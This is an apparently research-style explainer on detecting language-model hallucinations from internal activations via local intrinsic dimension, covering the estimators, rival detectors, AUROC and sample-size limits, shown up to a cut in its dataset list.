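# Local intrinsic dimension of language model activations as a hallucination signal

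## Detecting wrong answers from a language model's internal activations

A language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece. Its answer to a question can be fluent, confident in tone and wrong. Researchers call such an answer a hallucination. The term also covers text that a source document does not support, such as an invented detail in a summary, but in most hallucination experiments it means an answer to a factual question that does not match the known correct answer.

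Hallucination detection is the task of flagging a language model's wrong answers when the correct ones are not available. Many detectors use the text of the answer or the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Others use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally before it produces a word. Local intrinsic dimension (LID), which researchers compute from these activations, is roughly the number of independent directions in which a cloud of activation vectors spreads out around one of them.

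*Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yin, Srinivasa and Chang, 2024) includes an example in which a model is asked "Who played the title role in the Flint films?" and answers John Cusack. The correct answer is James Coburn. A detector receives the question and the model's answer, and must return a number that is higher the more suspect the answer is. It never sees the correct answer, called the reference answer, which researchers use afterwards to check whether the detector gave higher numbers to wrong answers.

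*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets. It defines the ideal detector as a function that takes a question and an answer and returns 0 if the answer agrees in meaning with a truthful one and 1 otherwise. Real detectors return a continuous score, and the user picks the threshold above which to distrust an answer. The benchmark tests detection on whole responses. Finer versions of the task look for the false sentence or name in a longer text, which matters less when the whole answer is two words long.

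Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argue that a model's internal state should contain information about an error it has just made. A model outputs each word before it works out the next, so it can begin a sentence that has few true endings. In March 2023, for example, GPT-4 continued "Pluto is the smallest" with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false because Pluto is the second largest. However, a model that has written "The sun orbits the Earth" is more likely to go on to call this an old misconception than a model that has written "The Earth orbits the sun". If true and false statements lead to different continuations, the internal state after each must also differ. This argument doesn't establish what form the difference takes or whether it is large enough to be useful.

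### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using that vector and those of the tokens before it. The vector a layer produces for a token is called an activation, or hidden state. Llama-2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. A ten-token answer therefore produces 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers. After the top layer, the model converts the newest token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. It then selects one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

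Most detectors of this kind use a single vector per answer, which requires choosing a token position and a layer. The usual position is the last token of the answer. Each token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole question and the whole answer. Yin and colleagues chose it for that reason, and *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still uses it in a study of 11 models. The final token of the question would not work, because its vector is computed before the answer and is the same whichever answer the model writes.

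A model often keeps generating text after it has answered, repeating itself or drifting to another subject, and the last token's vector then reflects the end of the text more than the answer. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) therefore cuts the text at the end of the first sentence and reads the vector there. Orgad and colleagues found in 2025 that the best position was the token of the exact answer, such as "Coburn" in a longer sentence, but locating that token requires either the reference answer or a second model. Li and colleagues instead average the vectors of all the answer's tokens. Averaging is less sensitive to a bad ending, but it includes early tokens, whose vectors are computed without the later ones.

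Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that intermediate layers should work best for detecting wrong answers, because the top layers mainly predict the next token and the bottom layers mainly process low-level features of the input. Wang and colleagues repeatedly found that a trained detector worked best on a middle layer, but its exact depth varied with the model and the dataset, so it can't be fixed in advance.

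### Global and local intrinsic dimension

It takes three numbers to describe where a dot on a curled sheet of paper is in a room. But its distances from the paper's left and bottom edges are enough to find it on the sheet, however the sheet is curled. The paper therefore has an intrinsic dimension of two, even though the space around it has three dimensions.

Each activation is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, but its coordinates need not vary independently, and the activations of a few thousand answers may lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions. Yin and colleagues' estimates for Llama-2 mostly range from 6 to 30. Counting the flat directions that the points span would overestimate the dimension because the surface is curved. A curled sheet of paper, for example, is two-dimensional but extends in three directions. The dimension therefore has to be estimated in small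 neighbourhoods, where the surface is nearly flat. There, the number of points within a given distance grows at a rate that depends on the dimension. Doubling the distance takes in about twice as many points along a line, four times as many on a surface and eight times as many in a solid volume.

Now suppose the room contains a sheet of paper with a thread hanging from its edge and some dust floating in the corner. An estimator applied to the whole collection returns one number, the global intrinsic dimension, which may not describe any of the parts well. The local intrinsic dimension is the dimension at a single point, which is near 1 on the thread, near 2 on the paper, and near 3 in the dust.

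Wang and colleagues compute one global intrinsic dimension per layer, from the distances between every point and its two nearest neighbours, to help decide which layer's activations to use. Ranking individual answers requires a local estimate, which gives a number for each answer. Yin and colleagues chose a maximum-likelihood estimator because it works at a single point.

Local dimension can't be estimated from a single activation, because one point could lie on a line or a surface. The detector therefore stores activations from other answers, called the reference set, and finds the new answer's nearest neighbours among them. The resulting estimate is relative to the reference set and can change if the set changes.

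Cho and colleagues distinguish the number of directions in which activations vary from the number that help to tell correct answers from wrong ones. For example, activations might vary in fifteen directions because questions differ in topic, length and phrasing, while true and false answers differ along only one of them. Local dimension estimates the first number, and experiments are needed to determine whether it also carries information about truth.

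### Correctness labels and AUROC

To test a detector, researchers need to know whether each answer is correct, and thousands of answers are too many to mark by hand. Many use ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap. It finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, allowing gaps, and balances the fraction of the answer's words in that sequence against the fraction of the reference's words. If the reference is "James Coburn", the answer "John Cusack" scores 0. The correct answer "The role was played by James Coburn" contains the whole reference, but only two of its seven words match, so its balanced score is 0.44. Yin and colleagues count an answer as correct if it scores at least 0.5, while *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) uses a cut-off of 0.3. With the balanced score, the seven-word answer passes at 0.3 but fails at 0.5.

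An entailment model, a smaller network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, does not depend on exact wording. It can accept "Coburn did" as a match for "James Coburn" when it has the question as context. The third option, now common, is to have a strong language model judge the answer, given the question and the reference. Both Li and colleagues and *The Illusion of Progress* use OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as judge. Li and colleagues drop refusals, in which the model declined to commit itself, whereas *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations.

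Once answers are labeled correct or wrong, the standard measure of a detector is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose a detector gives three wrong answers the scores 14, 11 and 9, and three correct answers the scores 12, 8 and 7. The wrong answer has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs, all except 11 against 12 and 9 against 12, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A detector that ranked every wrong answer above every correct one would have an AUROC of 1, and one that gave all answers the same score would have an AUROC of 0.5, because a tie counts as half.

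AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by ten doesn't change it. Reversing the order turns 0.78 into 0.22, so it is important to know in advance whether high or low scores indicate a wrong answer. An AUROC of 0.78 doesn't mean that the detector classifies 78% of answers correctly, because the calculation uses no threshold. AUROC also doesn't measure calibration. As Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) note in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a detector can rank answers well even when its scores are far off as probabilities.

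### The rival detectors

Predictive entropy starts from the idea that a model which does not know an answer will spread its bets. For a question $x$ with possible answers $y$, it is

$$H(Y\mid x) = -\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log p(y\mid x),$$

where $p(y\mid x)$ is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Since no one can list every possible answer, researchers sample $N$ answers and take the average of $-\log p(y_i\mid x)$. Long answers have low probabilities merely because they multiply more factors together, so a variant by Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales divides each logarithm by the number of tokens.

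A model's predictive entropy can be high even when all its likely answers mean the same thing, because the probability is split between phrasings such as "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy to correct this. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy over groups. Two answers go into one group if an entailment model finds that each follows from the other, given the question. In the paper's example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Grouping the two Paris answers changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33.

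*HalluScan* (2026) uses a group's share of the sampled answers as its probability, so it doesn't need token probabilities. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses a multilingual embedding model to group the answers by similarity. If ten answers to the Flint question split into seven for Cusack, two for Coburn and one for somebody else, the entropy computed from shares is 0.80. If all ten had named Cusack, the entropy would be zero and the wrong answer would appear reliable. The literature review in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly describes the method as detecting a subset of hallucinations, the confabulations, in which the model's answers vary between attempts.

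Both entropies need repeated sampling, typically five or ten extra answers, and semantic entropy also needs the grouping step. Strictly speaking, they score the question rather than an individual answer, because all answers sampled for the same question share one entropy. Researchers therefore usually generate one more answer with little or no randomness and attach the correctness label to that.

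To measure P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues proposed, a researcher shows the model the original question and its proposed answer, offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and reads off the probability of the first. This requires only one set of next-token probabilities and no generated text. In tests on models of up to 52 billion parameters, Kadavath and colleagues found that judging its own answers is harder for a model than judging answers that people wrote, probably because it tends to rate its own output as plausible. Performance on short answers improved when the prompt also contained five sampled answers to the same question, but generating those samples takes more computation.

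A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled activations to predict whether an answer is correct. The best-known is SAPLMA, by Azaria and Mitchell, who wrote and collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They recorded the activations of one layer as the model read each statement, then trained a network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units to output the probability that the statement is true. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning topic-specific facts. Running a trained probe adds almost no computation, because the model has already computed the activations.

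SAPLMA is still in use. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces what a model knows back to its training data, applies it to the final token's activation at the layer that gave the best AUROC on held-out data. Other papers use the name for rather different set-ups. Yin and colleagues trained their version on 3,000 answers from each question-answering dataset, half of them truthful, and Li and colleagues trained theirs on averaged activations. Cho and colleagues used a simpler probe, a logistic regression, which relies on a single weighted sum of the activation's numbers. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues proposed a probe that learns to predict semantic entropy from the activations of one answer. It needs multiple sampled answers only during training but, like semantic entropy itself, presumably misses errors that a model repeats consistently.

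The choice between these methods depends partly on access to the model's activations. Someone who uses a model through a company's website can sample answers and compare them, but usually cannot read activations. Li and colleagues found that, on a small Llama model, detectors that sample repeatedly consistently needed more computation than those that reuse a single answer. A probe avoids that extra computation but needs labels, and labels from one set of questions may not suit another.

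In 2024 Yin, Srinivasa and Chang proposed estimating the local intrinsic dimension around the activation of an answer's last token at a middle layer, using its nearest neighbours in a reference set. They treat a higher dimension as a sign that the answer is wrong. The method doesn't require sampling more answers or training a classifier. They assume that a correct answer resembles natural human text and so has a simpler structure, while a hallucinated one mixes the human text of the prompt with the model's own and takes up more directions.

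## Estimating the local dimension around a single answer

To score an answer, Yin and colleagues measure the Euclidean distance from its activation to every activation in the reference set and keep the $T$ smallest distances, $Q_1 \le Q_2 \le \dots \le Q_T$. They use only these distances, not the directions in which the neighbours lie, and convert them into a dimension with a formula from 2004.

### From counting neighbours to a formula

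Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, started from the rule that the number of points within a given distance grows faster in higher dimensions. They assume that the data near the chosen point lie on a flat patch with $m$ dimensions, and that the density $f$ of the data is about the same all over that patch. A ball of radius $t$ on the patch has a volume of $V_m t^m$, where $V_m$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The expected number of the $n$ reference points within distance $t$ is then

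$$E[N(t)] = n f V_m t^m = c\,t^m,$$

where $c = n f V_m$ does not depend on $t$.

The observed count varies around this value. Levina and Bickel model it as a Poisson process, the usual model for events that happen independently at a given average rate, such as calls arriving at a switchboard. Here the radius $t$ takes the place of time, and an event occurs whenever a ball growing outwards from the chosen point reaches another reference point. The rate of events is the derivative of the expected count, $\lambda(t) = c\,m\,t^{m-1}$. The count is exactly binomial, because there are only $n$ points to reach, but the difference is negligible as long as the ball holds a small fraction of them.

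The method of maximum likelihood picks the values of $m$ and $c$ under which the observed distances are most probable. If the ball has grown to radius $R$ and reached $N$ points, at distances $Q_1$ to $Q_N$, the log-likelihood is the sum of the log rates at those distances minus the expected total count:

$$L(m,c) = \sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\!\left(c\,m\,Q_j^{\,m-1}\right) - c\,R^m.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives $c R^m = N$, so the fitted count equals the observed one. Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives

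$$\frac{N}{m} + \sum_{j=1}^{N}\log Q_j - c\,R^m \log R = 0.$$

Replacing $cR^m$ by $N$ leaves $N/m = \sum_j \log(R/Q_j)$. The density has dropped out. It is convenient to fix the number of neighbours and let the radius follow, so that $R = Q_T$. The $T$-th neighbour then contributes $\log 1 = 0$, and without that term the estimate is

$$\hat m = \frac{T-1}{\sum_{j<T}\left(\log Q_T - \log Q_j\right)}.$$

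Levina and Bickel write the likelihood in terms of the density, which produces extra terms in $V_m$, but these cancel and the result is the same. Yin and colleagues call the detector that uses this estimate LID-MLE.

Among the neighbours inside radius $Q_T$, the fraction closer than $r$ should be $(r/Q_T)^m$. Each $\log(Q_T/Q_j)$ then behaves like a random draw with mean $1/m$, so the formula estimates $m$ by inverting the average of these logarithms. Levina and Bickel used the same fact to show that replacing $T-1$ with $T-2$ removes a slight upward bias, and that the standard deviation of the estimate is then about $m/\sqrt{T-3}$.

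That error is large for a single point. With 20 neighbours and a true dimension of 15, the standard deviation is 3.6, whereas the average dimensions of wrong and correct answers in Yin and colleagues' data differ by only two or three. With 500 neighbours, the standard deviation falls to 0.7. Levina and Bickel could use 10 to 20 neighbours because they assumed that all points in a dataset shared one dimension and averaged the estimates over them. A hallucination detector has to score each answer separately, so it can only reduce the error by using more neighbours.

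### Two worked examples

Suppose $T = 5$ and the five nearest reference activations are at distances 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.0. The four logarithms are $\log(2.0/1.0) = 0.693$, $\log(2.0/1.2) = 0.511$, $\log(2.0/1.5) = 0.288$ and $\log(2.0/1.8) = 0.105$. Their mean is 0.399, and the estimated dimension is $1/0.399$, or about 2.5.

A second answer has neighbours at 1.6, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0. The logarithms are now 0.223, 0.163, 0.105 and 0.051, with a mean of 0.136, so the estimate is about 7.4. The fifth neighbour is as far away as before, but the others lie much closer to it. This is what a higher dimension looks like from the inside, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface, and that is where most of the neighbours end up. (Five neighbours are far too few in practice, since the standard deviation would be about 70% of the dimension.)

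Since $\log(Q_T/Q_j) = \log Q_T - \log Q_j$, the estimate equals $1/\log(Q_T/G)$, where $G$ is the geometric mean of the $T-1$ smaller distances. Doubling every distance does not change the estimate, so an answer doesn't get a high score merely because the reference activations around it are sparse.

One very close neighbour can greatly lower the estimate. If the nearest neighbour in the second example were at a distance of 0.01 instead of 1.6, perhaps because the reference set contained nearly the same question and answer, the estimate would drop from 7.4 to 0.7. With several hundred neighbours, one such point matters much less.

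### Answers far from the reference set

The derivation assumes that the chosen point lies among the reference points. If the point lies well outside them, the estimate can be far too high. Suppose an answer and five reference points lie on a straight line, with the reference points at distances of 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.0 from the answer. The estimate is 2.5, as in the first example. If the answer is ten units further from the reference points, the distances become 11.0, 11.2, 11.5, 11.8 and 12.0, and the estimate rises to 18.6, although all the points still lie on a one-dimensional line.

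The gaps between the neighbours' distances are the same as before, but they are now small compared with the distances. When all the ratios are close to 1, $\log(Q_T/Q_j)$ is roughly $(Q_T - Q_j)/Q_T$, so the estimate is roughly $Q_T$ divided by the average of $Q_T - Q_j$. The estimate therefore grows roughly in proportion to $Q_T$ as the answer moves away. A high value can mean that the activations around an answer vary in many directions or that the answer is isolated, and we can't determine which from the estimate alone.

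The general definition of local intrinsic dimension makes the problem clearer. Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, take $F(r)$ to be the probability that a random data point falls within distance $r$ of the chosen one, and define the dimension as

$$\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}.$$

If $F(r)$ is proportional to $r^m$, the fraction equals $m$ at every radius. For a point in an empty region, $F(r)$ is zero until the ball reaches the nearest data and then climbs steeply. The fraction is large just beyond that radius and undefined below it, so the limit doesn't exist, but the estimator still returns a number. Anderberg and colleagues also cite empirical evidence that outliers in real datasets tend to have high local dimension.

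### Correcting for curvature and uneven density

Real activations may lie on a curved surface or have varying density. The neighbour count then departs from $c\,t^m$, and the departure grows with the radius. The plain estimate also tends to be too low when the true dimension is high. Levina and Bickel found this bias in all the methods they compared, and attributed it mainly to having too few points in small neighbourhoods.

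Gomtsyan, Mokrov and colleagues (2019), in *Geometry-Aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, proposed a correction called GeoMLE. They replace the rate of the Poisson process by

$$\lambda(t) = V_m t^{m-1}\left(m f + t^2\,\delta(t)\right),$$

where $\delta(t)$ stands for the effects of curvature and changing density. These are unknown, but the extra term shrinks to nothing as $t$ approaches zero. Yin and colleagues print the extra term with one power of $t$ too few, apparently a slip, since the regression they go on to describe has the same form as the original.

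Gomtsyan and colleagues do not try to compute $\delta$. They estimate the dimension at several radii and extrapolate to radius zero:

1. Draw several bootstrap samples from the reference set, that is, random samples of the same size in which some points appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each neighbour count $T$ between a lower and an upper limit, compute the distance $Q_T$ and the plain estimate $\hat m_T$ in every bootstrap sample.
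3. Average both quantities over the samples to get $\bar Q_T$ and $\bar m_T$, and record the variance $\sigma_T^2$ of the estimates.
4. Fit a curve, $\bar m_T \approx m_0 + \eta_1 \bar Q_T + \eta_2 \bar Q_T^2$, giving each value of $T$ a weight of $1/\sigma_T^2$.
5. Report $m_0$, the height of the curve at radius zero.

If the plain estimates were 9.5 at radius 1, 8.0 at radius 2 and 5.5 at radius 3, the fitted parabola would be $10 - 0.5\,Q^2$, and GeoMLE would return 10.

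In the original tests, with 1,000 points per dataset, the correction made a large difference in high dimensions. For a 50-dimensional normal distribution, the plain estimate was 27 and GeoMLE gave 50. GeoMLE was the most accurate of six methods on more than 80% of 45 synthetic datasets. It helped less in low dimensions, where it estimated 2.6 for a rolled-up two-dimensional sheet and the plain estimator gave 2.0. There is also little evidence that it handles uneven density better. On a five-dimensional sphere, uneven sampling lowered both estimates by 0.2, the plain one from 4.8 to 4.6 and GeoMLE's from 5.1 to 4.9.

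The extrapolation is more delicate for activations than the example with radii 1, 2 and 3 suggests. In ten dimensions, the radius that contains 500 neighbours is only $5^{1/10} \approx 1.17$ times the radius that contains 100. If the smaller radius is 1, the regression is fitted between 1 and 1.17 and then extended to zero, a distance almost six times the width of the fitted range. Small irregularities in the plain estimates can therefore shift the result considerably.

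### Two nearest neighbours

Many studies of neural networks estimate dimension with TwoNN, a method by Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For every point in a dataset, it takes the ratio $\mu = Q_2/Q_1$ of the distances to the second and first nearest neighbours. If the density is constant as far as the second neighbour, the share of points with a ratio below $\mu$ is

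$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d},$$

where $d$ is the dimension. Rearranged, this is $-\log(1 - F(\mu)) = d \log \mu$. The method sorts the ratios, uses each one's rank as its value of $F$, plots $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log\mu$, and fits a straight line through the origin whose slope is the dimension. Facco and colleagues leave out the 10% of points with the largest ratios, because a few extreme values can tilt the line.

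A quicker version uses only the median ratio, at which $F = 0.5$, and gives $d = \log 2/\log\mu$. A median ratio of 1.07 corresponds to a dimension of about 10. The same formula also appears in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026).

TwoNN relies on the same local assumptions as the two maximum-likelihood methods, a flat surface and a Poisson process (*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, 2025), but has the advantage of needing them to hold only over a very short range. It works for a dataset, which has thousands of ratios to fit, but a single answer has only one. Putting $T = 2$ into Levina and Bickel's formula gives $1/\log(Q_2/Q_1)$, and in a space whose true dimension is 10, half of all points would get a value below 7.2 or above 34.8. That is too noisy for ranking answers, but not a problem for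 comparing whole layers, as in Wang and colleagues' work on layer selection.

Facco and colleagues showed that TwoNN's estimate depends on scale. They scattered points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With around 1,000 points, TwoNN estimated a dimension of 2. With more points, neighbours were closer together, so the noise had more effect on the distances between them and the estimate rose. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to more distant neighbours, which makes it less sensitive to noise and lets researchers measure how the dimension changes with scale.

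### A check on data of known dimension

No one knows the true dimension of a language model's activations, so Yin and colleagues tested the estimators on artificial data. They generated 1,000 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the same number as Llama-2-7B's activations. In one dataset the points lay on a sphere with 10 intrinsic dimensions, and in another they followed a normal distribution with 20 intrinsic dimensions. They also made a noisy version of each dataset.

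| Dataset | True dimension | TwoNN | MLE | GeoMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 10 | 8.78 | 8.63 | 8.65 |
| Sphere with noise | 10 | 13.97 | 11.45 | 9.64 |
| Normal | 20 | 17.54 | 15.54 | 20.33 |
| Normal with noise | 20 | 17.81 | 15.72 | 22.36 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that GeoMLE is generally the most accurate estimator. It was clearly the best on the noisy sphere and the clean normal data, while TwoNN was slightly closer on the other two datasets. A fourth estimator, based on a nearest-neighbour graph, returned values between 2 and 9, which were far too low on every dataset. The plain estimator underestimated the dimension of the normal data by more than four, but it still gave the 20-dimensional data a higher estimate than the 10-dimensional data. That may be enough for a detector, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Yin and colleagues similarly argue that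 comparisons between values matter more than the values themselves.

The check gives only limited support for a detector. Each entry is one figure for a whole dataset, so it doesn't show how accurate the estimate is at a single point. Noise also raised the plain estimate for the sphere by 2.8 dimensions, about as much as the typical difference between wrong and correct answers. If some activations are noisier for reasons unrelated to whether the answers are correct, the plain estimator could make those answers look more likely to be wrong.

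### The choice of *T* and *n*

A small $T$ gives a noisy estimate, and a large $T$ includes points that are not near the answer. The size of the reference set, $n$, also matters, because adding points brings the $T$ nearest ones closer. Yin and colleagues used 500 neighbours in their main experiments and generated 2,000 answers per dataset. If the reference set contained all of those answers, a neighbourhood would include a quarter of them.

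They then varied $T$ and $n$. The range of 6 to 30 in their estimates comes from this experiment. As $T$ increased, the estimated dimension fell and detection improved, with the highest AUROC when $T$ approached $n$. About 200 neighbours were enough to match or beat the best entropy-based detector.

An estimate with $T$ close to $n$ is hard to call local. Levina and Bickel's analysis requires $T/n$ to approach zero, both for the Poisson model and for the assumption of constant density. When $T = n$, the formula reduces to $1/\log(Q_n/G)$, where $Q_n$ is the distance to the farthest point in the reference set and $G$ is the geometric mean of the distances to all the others. Every answer is then compared with the same points, so the scores differ only because the answers are in different positions relative to those points. An answer gets a high score if the whole reference set is at roughly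 the same distance from it, and a low score if it has many close neighbours and a few distant ones. The score depends on where the answer lies relative to the entire reference set, and it would be a coincidence if it matched the number of directions in which activations vary nearby.

Part of the improvement could come from lower noise. Under the Poisson model, the standard deviation falls from about 7% of the dimension at 200 neighbours to 4.5% at 500. But under the same model, bias from curvature and uneven density grows over this range, and Yin and colleagues warn that too large a $T$ violates the local-ball condition. The AUROC kept rising anyway, which suggests that the useful information may not be very local.

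They also found that, with $T$ held fixed, a larger reference set gave lower estimates, which fits poorly with the simple model. Larger samples raised the estimates in Facco and colleagues' noisy plane and in Levina and Bickel's simulations with normal data, where they reduced the downward bias at large neighbour counts. One possible explanation is that the activations form tight clusters, for example of answers to similar questions. A larger reference set is then more likely to contain a few very close matches, which pull the estimate down, as in the example with a neighbour at 0.01.

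### How many reference points a given dimension needs

A neighbourhood can be small only if enough reference points lie close to the answer. Suppose 2,000 reference points are spread evenly through a ball centred on the answer. In two dimensions, the 20 nearest points lie within a tenth of the ball's radius. In ten dimensions, they extend to 63% of the radius, and the 500 nearest, a quarter of all the points, extend to 87%.

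Physicists met this problem when they tried to measure the dimension of chaotic systems from recorded data. They usually estimated the correlation dimension, which comes from the rate at which the number of pairs of points closer than $r$ grows with $r$. Smith (1988), in *Intrinsic limits on dimension calculations*, calculated a minimum size for a dataset from two effects: large neighbourhoods run into the edge of the data, and small ones fall into the gaps between points. Eckmann and Ruelle (1992), in *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems*, put a ceiling on the dimension that $N$ points can reveal, which *Estimating fractal dimensions* (2021) gives as

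$$d_{\max} = \frac{2\log N}{\log(1/\rho)}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the counting radius as a fraction of the dataset's diameter. The formula follows from counting pairs. There are about $N^2/2$ pairs, and a fraction of roughly $\rho^d$ of them are closer than $\rho$ times the diameter. If $N^2\rho^d$ is below 1, there are probably no pairs that close.

With $\rho = 0.1$, the ceiling on the estimated dimension is 5.4 for 500 points, 6 for 1,000, 6.6 for 2,000 and 10 for 100,000. Estimating a dimension of 15 would need about 30 million points. *Estimating fractal dimensions* includes a test on a simulated system whose dimension is 6.91 according to a separate method. The estimate from 500 points was between 5.6 and 5.9, slightly above the ceiling, and the range from 10,000 points included 6.91.

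The ceiling is sensitive to $\rho$, rising to 15 for 2,000 points at $\rho = 0.37$. But the formula counts pairs of points across the whole dataset, whereas the score of a single answer uses only the $n$ distances from that answer. The same counting argument for one point halves the ceiling, to 3.3 at $\rho = 0.1$ and 7.6 at $\rho = 0.37$. Estimates of 10 or 15 from a few thousand activations must therefore rely mostly on distances comparable to the diameter of the reference set.

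Finding the exact whole-number dimension requires more data. Grillet and Souto (2022), in *Effective Estimation of the Dimension of a Manifold from Random Samples*, asked how many points give a 90% chance of finding it. For a four-dimensional torus, they could guarantee this with 18,262 points, and a heuristic calculation, supported by their simulations, lowered the number to 1,958. For ten dimensions, their guarantee requires at least 139,412 points, and more as the volume of the surface increases. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), which applies TwoNN to neural networks, treats its estimates as lower bounds because the required sample grows exponentially with the dimension.

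*Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data* (2019) introduced an estimator that gets around the limit for some data and works with fewer points than dimensions. With about 100 points, its error was around 1%, almost regardless of the dimension. It uses distances across the whole dataset and requires the surface to be flat or only slightly curved. It produces one estimate for the whole dataset, so it can't score individual answers.

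These limits apply to finding the correct dimension, which a detector doesn't need to do. An error that shifts every answer's estimate by the same amount leaves the AUROC unchanged. Only errors that vary between answers matter, such as the increase for an isolated answer or the drop for an answer with a near-duplicate in the reference set. These errors could help or harm the detector, depending on whether such answers tend to be wrong or correct.

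## The original hallucination detector and its results

Yin and colleagues score many answers together. Each answer's neighbours are other answers from the same model, so the method can start with just a set of questions and one answer to each.

### The procedure

1. Give the model $n$ questions and let it write one answer to each.
2. For every answer, store the last token's activation at each layer.
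3. At each layer, find the $T$ nearest neighbours of every answer in the reference set, and estimate the answer's local dimension with LID-MLE or LID-GeoMLE.
4. Add up the estimates of all $n$ answers at each layer, find the layer with the largest sum, and go one layer higher.
5. Rank the answers by their local dimension at that layer. The higher the dimension, the more suspect the answer.

An answer must not count as its own neighbour, because its distance to itself is zero, which would make one of the logarithms in the formula infinite.

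An answer's score depends on the other answers in the batch. "John Cusack" could rank high among 2,000 trivia answers and lower in another batch, even though its activation is the same. To check new answers later, a user can store the activations and the chosen layer, then compute only the distances from each new activation to the stored ones.

### The layer rule

Written as a formula, step 4 selects the layer

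$$l^* = 1 + \arg\max_l \sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat m\!\left(x_i^{(l)}\right),$$

where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the activation of answer $i$ at layer $l$. The rule comes from plots of the summed dimension for layers 1 to 30 of Llama-2-7B. On all four datasets that Yin and colleagues used, the sum rises from the bottom layers to the middle ones and then falls towards the top. They call this shape a hunchback, and Ansuini and colleagues had found it in image-recognition networks in 2019. Their interpretation is that the lower layers gather information from the context, and the upper layers condense it into what the model needs to choose the next word.

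Yin and colleagues also plotted the detector's AUROC at each layer. It rises and falls much as the intrinsic dimension does, but one or two layers later. They suggest that a model first encodes the information and then needs another layer or two to turn it into something that indicates truthfulness. They left testing this explanation to future work. Their rule for choosing a layer uses a lag of exactly one layer.

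The match between the curves is only weak evidence that a high summed dimension makes detection possible. Trained probes also work best on middle layers, so almost any quantity that peaks in the middle of the network would identify roughly the right layers. The rule assumes that the main peak is in the middle, but Wang and colleagues found that the highest peak in newer models is often near the output.

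Applying the rule takes no labels, but Yin and colleagues used labels to find it. They noticed the lag by comparing the dimension curves with AUROC on the same four datasets they then used to report their results. They fitted only one small whole number this way, so the detector probably gained only a slight advantage. Testing on a fifth dataset, set aside until the end, would have shown the size of that advantage.

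### Whether the reference set needs labels

The procedure above needs no labels if the reference set contains all of the model's answers, but if it contains only correct answers, someone must first determine which ones are correct.

The paper's description of the method favours the label-free version but does not confirm it. Yin and colleagues define the dataset as the $n$ inputs whose answers they want to judge before knowing the truth, and they look for each answer's neighbours in that dataset. However, in a later analysis of how the dimension changes from one token to the next, they use a separate set of correct answers as the reference points. For the main experiments, they report the number of neighbours and the number of answers but not whether they removed the wrong answers, so only the code behind those results could settle the question.

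The two versions would measure different things. If the reference set consists of correct answers, a wrong answer may lie outside the cloud of reference points, where the estimator returns values that are too high. The detector would then be partly an outlier detector, flagging answers that don't resemble known correct ones. That may well be useful, but it would be fairer to compare it with a trained probe, which also uses labels, than with entropy methods, which don't.

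The two versions could differ greatly on HotpotQA, the hardest of the four datasets. Llama-2-7B answered 26% of its questions correctly, or about 520 out of 2,000. If the reference set contained only the correct answers, then with $T = 500$ almost all of them would count as neighbours of every answer, and the estimate would no longer be local. If it contained all 2,000 answers, about three quarters of the possible neighbours would be wrong answers.

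### Models, questions and baselines

Yin and colleagues tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, which were leading open models in 2023 but have since been superseded. They report similar observations from preliminary tests on the older Llama and OPT models but give no figures.

The questions came from four datasets:

- **CoQA** has questions about a short passage, such as a story about two children picking flowers, followed by "Was Max an older brother?"
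- **TydiQA** has questions about an encyclopedia passage, for example about when the Kingdom of Aksum ended. Yin and colleagues used its English part.
- **TriviaQA** has general-knowledge questions without a passage, such as who directed *The Cable Guy*.
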